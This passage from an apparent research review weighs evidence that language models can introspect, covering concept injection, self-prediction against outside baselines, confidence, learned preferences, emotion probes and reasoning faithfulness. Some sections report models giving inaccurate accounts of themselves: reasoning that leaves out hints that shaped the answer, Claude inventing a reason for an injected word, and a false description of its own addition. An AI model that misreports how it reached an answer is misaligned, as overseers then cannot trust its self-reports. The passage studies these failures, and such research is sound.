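The model's answers became more useful. With equal numbers of trials with and without an injection, accuracy would have risen from 55% to 78%, and the information in each answer from about 0.06 to 0.28 bits. The new d′ was about 1.8. This was an increase if the original false-alarm rate was above about one in 850 and a decrease if it was lower, but the rate was too low for the experiment to measure. If d′ fell, the answers became more informative only because the model said "yes" more readily.

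A small trained adjustment to the model had a larger effect, raising detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used in training, still with no observed false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate stayed the same, d′ rose by at least 2.3. The researchers think the adjustment mainly made the model more assertive about signals it already had, because the parts of the network involved in detection stayed largely the same.

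They also trained five models to prefer answers that affirm having internal states over answers that deny having them. In the most successful version, the preferred answers said that something in the model plays the role that feelings play in people. This improved detection in all five models, with false alarms near zero. Training them to use emotional language greatly increased false alarms, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. Learning to deny having internal states therefore seems to suppress some true reports.

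But before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported injections equally often whether or not there was one, and its main gate responded much less to injections than it did afterward. The training seems to have given it both a default "no" and the ability to depart from that default when there is an injection.

### Signals that fade before the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to look for reports that never reach the output. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

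They injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen's 64 layers. The probability of "yes" began to differ between trials with and without an injection at about layer 48. The difference was greatest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability after an injection approached 100%. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. It also fell near the end in two larger models.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations but did not test them. Developers may have trained the model not to claim unusual abilities, its training text may contain few descriptions of AI systems that introspect, or it may answer "no" to unfamiliar questions. A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, gave balanced accuracy of 68% to 84%, compared with 50.1% for a direct question about injection without any extra document. The vaguer question might avoid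 a learned denial. It might also be easier, since an injected concept can seem salient without the model recognizing that anyone has interfered with it.

The fading signal shows that the final "no" does not reflect all the information in the network, but not that the model recognized the injection and then concealed it. The researchers accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that finding a concept in a middle layer may show only that the injection still has effects there. The "yes" signal is closer to a report, but it too existed only as a pattern that researchers had to decode.

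Injecting at a late layer can produce a wrong answer without any suppression. Llama 3.1 8B could locate altered sentences only when the injection was at an early layer. Using the logit lens, Hahami and colleagues found that the correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. A later injection may leave a trace, but the model has too few layers left to turn that trace into an answer.

Researchers can also make a model detect an injection but report the wrong location. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. In the experiment with ten labeled words, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* identifies one or two heads in each model that help select the reported position. When the researchers made these heads attend to a word they had not altered, the models most often named that word, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. Other heads mainly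 controlled whether the models reported a change at all. The models were therefore right that something had changed but often wrong about where, and a scorer who checked only the location would have marked the whole answer wrong.

### Trained denial without ground truth

These experiments can identify a false "no" because the researchers know when they have injected something. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) studies denials of preferences and experience, for which no such check exists. It analyzes 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", wrote a response to it, and then described and rated the quality of its thinking.

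Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first answers and denied having experience in 18.0% of final answers. Of the 115 models, 84 made these denials in no more than a quarter of conversations at either stage. Rates differed greatly between developers, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models making denials in 82% to 95% of conversations and Meta's Llama models almost never doing so. This fits DeTure's view that the denials result from companies' training decisions, although the study did not examine the training.

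DeTure argues that the denials misrepresent the models, partly because a model that says it has no preferences will still choose a prompt. But a model will produce a prompt whenever someone asks for one, so choosing one is weak evidence of a preference. DeTure also argues that models that deny having preferences are still drawn to writing about consciousness. They chose such themes in 30.8% of conversations, compared with 53.2% when models did not make this denial. DeTure attributes this to training that suppresses the vocabulary of consciousness but not the interest in it. The evidence for this interest comes largely from another language model's interpretation of 100 prompts.

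Some models changed their answers during the conversation. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time and denied having experience 85% of the time. These answers could be consistent, because a system could have preferences without having experiences.

DeTure acknowledges that the study measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate. If a model would deny having experience regardless of its internal state, its denial could be true but would give us no information about that state, as with the reporter that always says "no". The same is true of a model that would always claim to have experience, so the 84 models that rarely made denials may have no better access to their internal states than the ones that usually did.

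## What must a model's accuracy beat besides chance?

A model can report its internal state far more accurately than chance without using that state, because the answer can often be inferred from other evidence. Suppose a user gives a model a letter and asks whether its activations represent anger. A model that says "yes" after furious letters and "no" after friendly ones will usually be right, but anyone who read the letters could do as well. The model's own words can also reveal the answer, as when Gemini judged its temperature from a sentence it had just written. Nisbett and Wilson's observers similarly matched people's explanations of their own judgments without any access to those people's minds.

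Researchers also compare a model's accuracy with the accuracy an outsider could achieve without access to the model's internal state. The outsider can be another language model or a simple classifier that sees only the input. Researchers can also write a prompt that imitates the effect of an injection and check whether the model can tell the prompt from the injection.

### Predictions by another model

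In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than other models predict it. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation to see what it did. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

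Researchers trained Llama 3 70B on examples of its own answers, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's answers. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama was about 17 points more accurate, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, so the first result was not due to Llama being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more training did not close the gap.

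In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although it had never been trained on predictions of its new answers. A model that had memorized facts about its behavior would have kept predicting the old answers.

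Binder and colleagues suspect that the models predict their answer by first working it out internally. This would explain why they could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they would have had to work out much of the story first. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves because they can use their own learned concepts, but does not think this shows any awareness of their own processing. Similarly, a person can predict their answer to a quiz question better than a stranger can, just by answering it silently.

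### Predictions by a near twin

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and each model is most similar to itself. A model might therefore predict itself best simply because similar models predict each other well. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility with 21 open models, which they did not train for the task.

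They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and separately asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?". If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near twin, such as the same model trained from different random starting values.

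A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched its twin's. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only about 0.03 lower. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the questions. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct next word that could make the models agree.

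The researchers tested for an advantage beyond what similarity predicts, which may be too strict. If a model's answers were a noisy copy of its own probabilities, they would also match another model's probabilities to the extent that the two models agreed, and the test would find no extra advantage. But here the models had almost no advantage of any kind.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Only GPT-4o did better than it would have by always giving the most common answer, and only slightly. Training may therefore give a model an advantage it lacked before.

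### Newer comparisons between models

Training does not always produce this advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their behavior. For example, renaming two parameters in a short program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the number of responses in which Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the program from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on cases like this about themselves and about each other, and each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

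Two other studies found an advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π*, models without any training for the task were better than other models at estimating how often they themselves would give various answers (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares explanations by how much they help someone predict a model's behavior. A model's explanations of itself helped more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any, also had an advantage. The other models all came from different families, however, so some of the advantage could be due to their being less similar to the model they explained.

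Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made a broader comparison with twelve models and nine tests of behavior. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The models predicted this rate for each of many school and university subjects, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

| Who made the prediction, and about whom | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
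|---|---|
| The model about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged, given the questions | 0.35 |

The last row makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. The predictions therefore contained some information about how AI assistants behave, but very little about how each model differs from other assistants.

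Blandfort and Pawar suggest why Binder and colleagues got a better result. A model can work out its answer to one prompt and then report the answer's second character. But it never computes how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so it may have no internal state from which to read this rate.

### A misleading sentence

The outsider can also be a model that reads the same text as the one reporting on itself. Song and colleagues asked two GPT models and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. They varied the true temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no particular style.

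All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one, whatever the true setting. Three of the models also reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants.

The researchers then showed all four models sentences written at low and high temperatures, along with the original request. The models that had written the sentences judged the temperature no better than the other models did, and no model beat chance. This suggests that Comșa and Shanahan's elephant sentences supported correct answers only because nobody had asked for a particular style.

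### A classifier that sees only the input

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) designed a test that seems to require a model to read its own activations. They recorded a model's activations while it read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They then chose a direction in the activations and divided the sentences into two groups by how far their activations lay along it. The model saw sentences labeled by group and had to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

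Singh and colleagues suspected that the labels were predictable from the sentences themselves. Ji-An and colleagues had found some of their directions by training a probe to detect unethical actions. For those directions, a model could label sentences by judging whether the action was wrong, without examining its activations.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before they trained the probe. The resulting direction was unrelated to ethics, but it still divided the sentences according to the model's activations. The model's accuracy fell almost to the accuracy of always choosing the more common group. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a model with access to its activations might still be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples.

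Ji-An and colleagues had also found the directions along which the activations varied most. For these, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average of each sentence's word vectors, taken before the network's layers process them. These vectors contain no information about how the model interprets the sentence as a whole. Given the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model. The model's success therefore does not show that it used its activations, although Singh and colleagues accept that it might have.

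They found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false statements that contradicted what they knew, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favored the true answer and the false one, divided each measure into three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well:

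| Model and answer | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier may have recognized how common the names were, since models tend to know more about things that appear often in their training data. The classifier learned from 450 examples while the models saw only 30, so this comparison was less fair than the first, but it does show that the names contained enough information to explain the models' accuracy.

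Researchers can avoid such shortcuts by changing an internal signal without changing the text. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that models trained on these changes relied less on information that only tends to accompany the signal.

### A prompt that imitates an injection

Concept injection leaves the text unchanged, so nobody can detect it by reading the prompt. But Lindsey's test compared trials with and without an injection, and an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model that noticed only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that recognized an injection.

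Singh and colleagues separated these two possibilities by adding trials in which they did not alter the activations but began the prompt with instructions such as "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." They call this the "gaslight" condition. They tested five open models, and four of them often reported an injected thought in this condition. The fifth, Qwen2.5 72B, almost never reported one in any condition. This table gives the results for three of the five:

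| Model | "Injection" when nothing happened | "Injection" after an injection | "Injection" after the obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

With ordinary trials as the control, Gemma seems to detect some injections and never raise a false alarm. With the obsessive prompts as the control, its d′ is about −1.2, because it reported an injection far more often on those prompts than when there was one. Its sensitivity therefore depends heavily on what it has to distinguish an injection from.

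The question was arguably unfair. The researchers had told the models that they might inject "thoughts", and the obsessive prompt does put a concept into a model's activations, although through words. The models could only answer that an injection had or had not happened, so Singh and colleagues ran another version in which the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt.

The models still did badly, but some could partly distinguish an injection from an obsessive prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injection on 40.2% of injection trials and 17.3% of obsessive-prompt trials, a d′ of about 0.7. It also attributed 37.6% of the injections to the prompt, so it could not reliably identify the cause. With another wording, it did close to chance. Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection on 28.9% of injection trials and 30.9% of obsessive-prompt trials.

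These mistakes are evidence against the claim that the models recognize injections as injections. They do not show that the models have no access to their internal states, because a model could notice a concept in its activations without knowing how it got there. People often recognize a tune in their heads without knowing where they heard it. Singh and colleagues agree that detecting a state and identifying its source are different abilities. They could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

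### If outsiders get better tools

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than any outside method that uses as little computation. Whether a model introspects therefore depends partly on what methods outsiders have. Suppose OLMo is better than any outsider at finding the altered sentence, until a researcher invents a more accurate probe that uses as little computation. By this definition, OLMo would have stopped introspecting although nothing in it had changed. This is an odd result, since we wouldn't say that a patient can no longer introspect pain because the hospital has bought a better scanner.

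The limit on computation answers some versions of this objection. A scanner that needs a vast amount of computation to detect a pain does not count against the patient, who can report it with little effort. Most new tools might require too much computation to matter.

But the probe that Rubin and colleagues used to outperform OLMo takes little computation. It reads the activations at layer 24 and needs about 46,000 multiplications to choose a sentence, while OLMo has to run the activations through about 40 more layers. The researchers first had to train the probe on 288 examples with known answers. If we count that training, we should presumably also count OLMo's, which took vastly more computation.

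A defender of the definition could say it covers every method an outsider could use, including those nobody has invented. In that case OLMo never introspected, and the probe only revealed this. Better tools would no longer change whether a model introspects, but we could never be confident that any model does, because someone might later find a method that needs less computation.

It is also unclear which computation to count. An outsider can copy a language model exactly, give the copy the same text and injection, and ask it the same question. The copy will be as accurate as the original and use as much computation. If we count all of that computation, the outsider always matches the model, so no model introspects. If we count only the computation needed after the state has arisen, the model needs less than the outsider because it has already processed the text. But an outsider who can read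 the model's activations also avoids processing the text again.

Geiping notes that the outside observer is hard to define for systems that people can copy. One could limit the observer's computation, or withhold information such as the training data or the random values from which training started. Different limits can give different answers about the same model. For example, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices based on randomly generated preferences, and it could then report those preferences with some accuracy. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who sees a single conversation cannot know the preferences, but one who can ask GPT-4o to make many choices can calculate them.

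The comparison with an outsider is most useful for deciding whether to ask the model. Song and colleagues want self-reports that could replace outside evaluators, and a self-report has little value for that purpose if a probe that needs little compute is more accurate. The comparison can also provide evidence about how the model reached its answer, because an advantage over outsiders has to come from something they lack. But whether the model consulted its own state depends on what happened inside the model, so building a better outside predictor doesn't change whether it did.

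### Two kinds of tie

Song and colleagues' definition also treats all ties alike, whether the model and the outsider are both nearly always wrong or both nearly always right.

In the temperature study, the models and the outsiders both scored at about chance. The models had no above-chance accuracy for introspection to explain, so the result counts against introspection under almost any definition. A model could still have had access that it didn't use in its answers, but the experiment gave no reason to think so.

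A tie between a model and an outsider is much less informative when both are almost always right. If someone breaks a leg, they and everyone around them will agree that they are in pain, but the injured person feels the pain while the others infer it from seeing the leg. Similarly, a model and an outsider could both be right 99% of the time even if the model used an internal state and the outsider only read the prompt.

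Song, Mahowald and Hu tried to avoid such ties. They used only the 294 of their 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest. They included nonsense in the word-prediction test because the models were almost always right about ordinary text.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the predictable variation in a model's behavior was specific to that model. The share was only about 4% for which subjects a model finds difficult, because models mostly struggle with the same subjects. Even perfect self-knowledge would give a model almost no advantage in predicting this. The share was up to about 97% for whether a model follows a company's rules while carrying out a task, so finding no advantage there is stronger evidence that models lack self-knowledge. But the models had to predict how a long interaction would go after seeing only the start, which would be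 hard even for a model that knew itself well.

When the subject and an outsider are both almost always right, researchers can learn from the comparison only by finding cases where the outsider's evidence suggests the wrong answer. For example, the injured person could pretend to feel fine. With a language model, researchers can inject a concept without changing the text, so an outsider who sees only the text has to guess. A model that still answers correctly must be responding to something internal.

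### A perfectly accurate alarm

Even then, the model may not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that could pass the test by reporting an alteration whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If every injection made the activations larger than they ever are otherwise, the rule would detect every injection and never raise a false alarm. Its reports would also be grounded, because the injection causes them. Another model or a classifier that saw only the text could do no better than chance. An obsessive prompt would not trigger a report unless it made the activations just as large. An outsider could match the rule's accuracy only by reading the activations and applying the same rule.

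Comșa and Shanahan's definition would count these reports as introspection. Singh and colleagues would not, because the alarm only reacts to the size of the activations. They compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. We can explain everything the strip does without saying it represents the temperature. A model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative also uses its activations to produce accurate answers, but nobody thinks it is introspecting.

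The simple alarm would fail a broader test. It would be wrong if something other than an injection made the activations unusually large, or if an injection left their size unchanged. Singh and colleagues recommend testing exactly such cases. But an engineer could add a rule for each new case until the alarm was accurate in every situation anyone had thought of, and it would still work in the same way.

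Another of their tests does not depend on accuracy. If a model represents that something has disturbed its processing, it should be able to use that information elsewhere, for example by being less confident in its next answer. The alarm has no connection to the rest of the model, so after printing its warning, the model would answer the next question as confidently as before.

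## Which internal states do models report accurately?

Language models report some internal states more accurately than others, just as a person can be right about having a toothache but wrong about why they chose their dentist. A single overall accuracy score would hide these differences. The way to check a report also depends on the state. Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its test results, but to check what it says about its mood they need a probe, which may itself be wrong.

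### What the model knows and how sure it is

When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", researchers can compare the claim with how often such answers are right, which should be nine times in ten. They can also compare it with the network's internal confidence, which may be high even when the answer is wrong. Most studies make the first comparison. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that a good score on it shows that a model can tell when it is right, but not that it knows anything about its internal operations.

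In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities large models give to multiple-choice answers are fairly close to how often those answers are right. But a model produces these probabilities whenever it chooses its next word, without making any statement about itself. When models state their confidence, they mostly overstate it, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

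Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared models' confidence ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 factual questions. Each model first chose one of four answers. In a separate query, the researchers showed the model its answer and had it pick one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.27 for the ratings and 0.03 to 0.11 for the probabilities. This comparison favors the probabilities, because the researchers had rescaled them to reduce the gap but had not rescaled the ratings. But the ratings were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling doesn't affect.

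The researchers then let the models decline to answer. A model's ratings helped predict which questions it would decline, even after controlling for its probabilities, so the ratings carried some extra information about its confidence. Adding an activation pattern for high confidence to Gemma made it decline less often, and reversing the pattern made it decline more often. Gemma therefore has an internal state of confidence that affects what it does. However, a model could use its confidence well when deciding whether to answer and still describe that confidence inaccurately.

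*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports because models' training data contains so much human introspection that they can imitate it convincingly. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model is shown a simulated teammate's results on practice questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should pass those on.

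A model could also pass on any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for clues such as the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the strongest remaining correlation between a model's earlier results and its decisions was 0.3. When Ackerman used the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities instead of its earlier results, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Some models almost never delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so the game may underestimate their self-knowledge.

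Ackerman also told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, a model has to work out what it would have said, though it could also change its answer by responding more randomly or choosing something implausible. According to Ackerman's 2026 summary of the work, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way that such strategies could not explain.

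Comparing models with each other is a harder test of whether their self-reports are accurate. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They then compared models on questions where one said yes and another said no. If a model's confidence reflected its own abilities, the model that said yes should have done better on those questions, but it did not once the researchers adjusted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

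On one set of math problems, models' confidence seemed to predict which of two models would do better, but only when one reasoned before answering and the other did not. When the researchers asked the reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models tried to solve it, so they were reporting on an attempt they had just made.

These findings are compatible if models' confidence is mostly an estimate of how hard a question is for language models in general. Ackerman's controls would not fully remove the effect of such an estimate, because models and people find different questions hard. The estimate could also lead Gemma to decline a question. A statement based on it would often be true and would depend on something inside the model, but would reveal little about how that model differs from others.

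### Learned preferences

Plunkett and colleagues devised the test with fictitious characters that Atkinson and colleagues later used. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in attributes such as ceiling height. In separate conversations, the models made choices and reported how much weight they gave each attribute, so they could not work out the weights by rereading the choices.

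The correlation between the reported weights and the weights inferred from new choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, which had not learned the characters' choices, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

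With a correlation of 0.54, differences in the inferred weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o reported, even though each reported weight was an average over as many as ten answers.

Training on reports also made the models' reports more accurate for new characters, whose preferences they had to imagine. GPT-4o's correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Common sense is harder to rule out as the source of this accuracy, because a model's ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like could shape both its choice and its explanation.

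Atkinson and colleagues, whose late copy of a model reached a correlation of 0.83 without any training on reports, also tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose according to the characters' preferences, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report those preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became negative. These models tended to claim preferences opposite to the ones they acted on, which is a milder, naturally occurring version of the reporter that always gives the opposite answer. The researchers do not know why this happened.

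The accuracy of the reports also depended on where in the network the preferences were stored. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40. When they trained only later layers, the correlation was about zero or negative. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put a preference into words can use it only if it is stored early enough. A model may therefore be unable to report a preference that guides its choices.

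The main doubt is whether these reports draw on the preferences. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected, because training on choices might also have taught the models the right descriptions, just as training can store "I am risk-seeking" as a fact. Atkinson and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They switched on only the parts of the trained addition to the network that mattered most for choosing and measured how much of the model's reporting ability returned, then did the reverse. Models that reported well needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than models that reported badly. In the models that reported well, reporting and choosing therefore seem to use many of the same parts. But the two groups overlapped on the researchers' measure of similarity, so a low score does not show that a particular model's correct reports don't draw on its preferences.

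### An injected concept

Models are much worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3 235B reported up to about half of injections but correctly named the concept in at most 13.9% of its coherent answers, about the same rate as Llama 3.1 405B.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that an injection can make a model produce the concept's word without any introspection. Models name the concept far more often than chance, since random guesses among the 821 concepts would almost never be right, but evidence of introspection requires that they name it more often than this effect alone would produce.

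The models' mistakes suggest that they may not have even partial access to the injected concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Their other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access, we would expect wrong answers related to the concept, such as "river" or "boat" after an injection of "oceans", but the wrong answers showed no such connection.

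Lederman and Mahowald also found that Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer on average, while correct names came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to detect something unusual, guess "apple", and name the correct concept mainly when the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected about as many injections as before. It mentioned the concept much less often, at least when they had injected it into the middle or later layers.

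When the concept was injected into earlier layers, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about it must have survived in what the network had stored from the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model could often pick the concept from a list of nine after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such traces can influence an answer without the model recognizing them as its own thoughts. There is better evidence that models can report the presence of an injection than that they can report its content.

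### Emotion-like states

Developers sometimes ask models to rate their own mood, and the ratings appear in assessments of the models' welfare. *Don't Ask*, first released in March 2026, compares such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 conversations with another model that played the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model a question, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, and removed the question before the conversation continued.

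The ratings and the probe scores often moved in opposite directions. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for all three fell. The researchers also compared each rating with the probe's score for the reply just before the question. Of the 32 combinations of model and state, 13 showed a significant positive link, and in those 13 the probe score explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings on average.

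The researchers also read the probes after the question, just as the model began to answer. The link was now significant in 19 combinations, and the probe explained 13.6% of the variation. Asking the question had typically moved the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. The rating therefore describes the model's state after the question better than its state before, which is the one the question was meant to measure.

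Even the later link may be misleading, because the network produces the probe score and the rating in the same step, and the probe might partly detect the rating. But the ratings depend on something inside the models, since shifting the activations along a probe's direction changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations.

The ratings may reflect the general mood of a conversation more than the model's own state. A model's ratings of how the user seemed correlated with its ratings of itself almost as strongly as its ratings of "the assistant" did. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings did not follow the intended state any more closely. The largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters, so the leading models might do better.

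The probes could be at fault, since they may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a state of the model that wrote it. But they passed two tests that did not involve ratings. Pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the tone of the models' replies as expected, and replies scored higher when the researchers asked for a happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive style. Even if a probe measures only the tone of a reply, a happiness rating that does not match the tone of the model's last reply is hard to interpret.

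### The steps of a computation

Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but tracing the network showed that it had not. Someone who knew arithmetic but had never studied Claude would also have described carrying the 1, so Claude's account was no better than an outsider's guess. Lindsey mentions descriptions of calculations among the self-reports that can fail the accuracy requirement.

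This is one example, and the tracing was incomplete. The question was also ambiguous. A person who is asked how they got 95 may explain why 95 is correct without trying to recall what went through their mind. If Claude was doing the same, its answer was a sound justification and not a false report. Researchers could distinguish justifications from reports by asking how to check the sum in one conversation and what steps the network actually took in another. A model that gave the schoolbook method both times would be wrong about itself in the second answer.

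When a model instead writes out the carrying in an addition problem before it answers, it continues from those steps to reach the answer. It can then describe the steps correctly by rereading them, without any access to how the network produced each line.

### The causes of an answer

Researchers can find out what caused an answer by changing the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may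 be different for current models.

A model may leave a cause out of its explanation without denying it. Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of this kind usually test whether models mention their influences without being asked, while theirs tests whether models can report an influence when asked. The shoppers in the stocking study failed a harder test, because they denied that position had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it. Even a correct answer about a hint would be weak evidence of introspection, since anyone who read the prompt could guess that the professor's opinion mattered.

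Lindsey tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could report a cause of its output that cannot be inferred from the prompt. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept "bread" into its activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a report of an intention should. But Claude's claim that it had intended the word was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

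This table compares the results. The figures measure different things and do not form a single ranking.

| State | Ground truth | Baseline | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Whether answers are right; answer probabilities | Visible signs of difficulty; other models' confidence | Correlation with decisions of at most 0.3 to nearly 0.5; no advantage over other models | It may only reflect how hard a question is for models in general |
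| Learned preferences | Weights inferred from choices | The model before training, −0.01 to 0.10 | Correlation of 0.50 to 0.54, and up to 0.83 in other models | Training may store a description along with the preference |
| The fact of an injection | The experimenter's record | False alarms and answers to similar questions | Large open models detect up to 32% and 54% | The injection may make "yes" more likely |
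| The injected concept | The experimenter's record | How often the injection alone produces the word | Large open models name up to 13% and 14% | The injection may explain the correct names |
| Emotion-like states | A probe | Probes for other states; ratings of the user | Where there is a link, the probe explains 2% of ratings before the question and 14% after it | The question changes the state, and the probe may measure only tone |
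| Steps of a computation | Tracing the network | A textbook explanation | A false account of addition | One example, and an ambiguous question |
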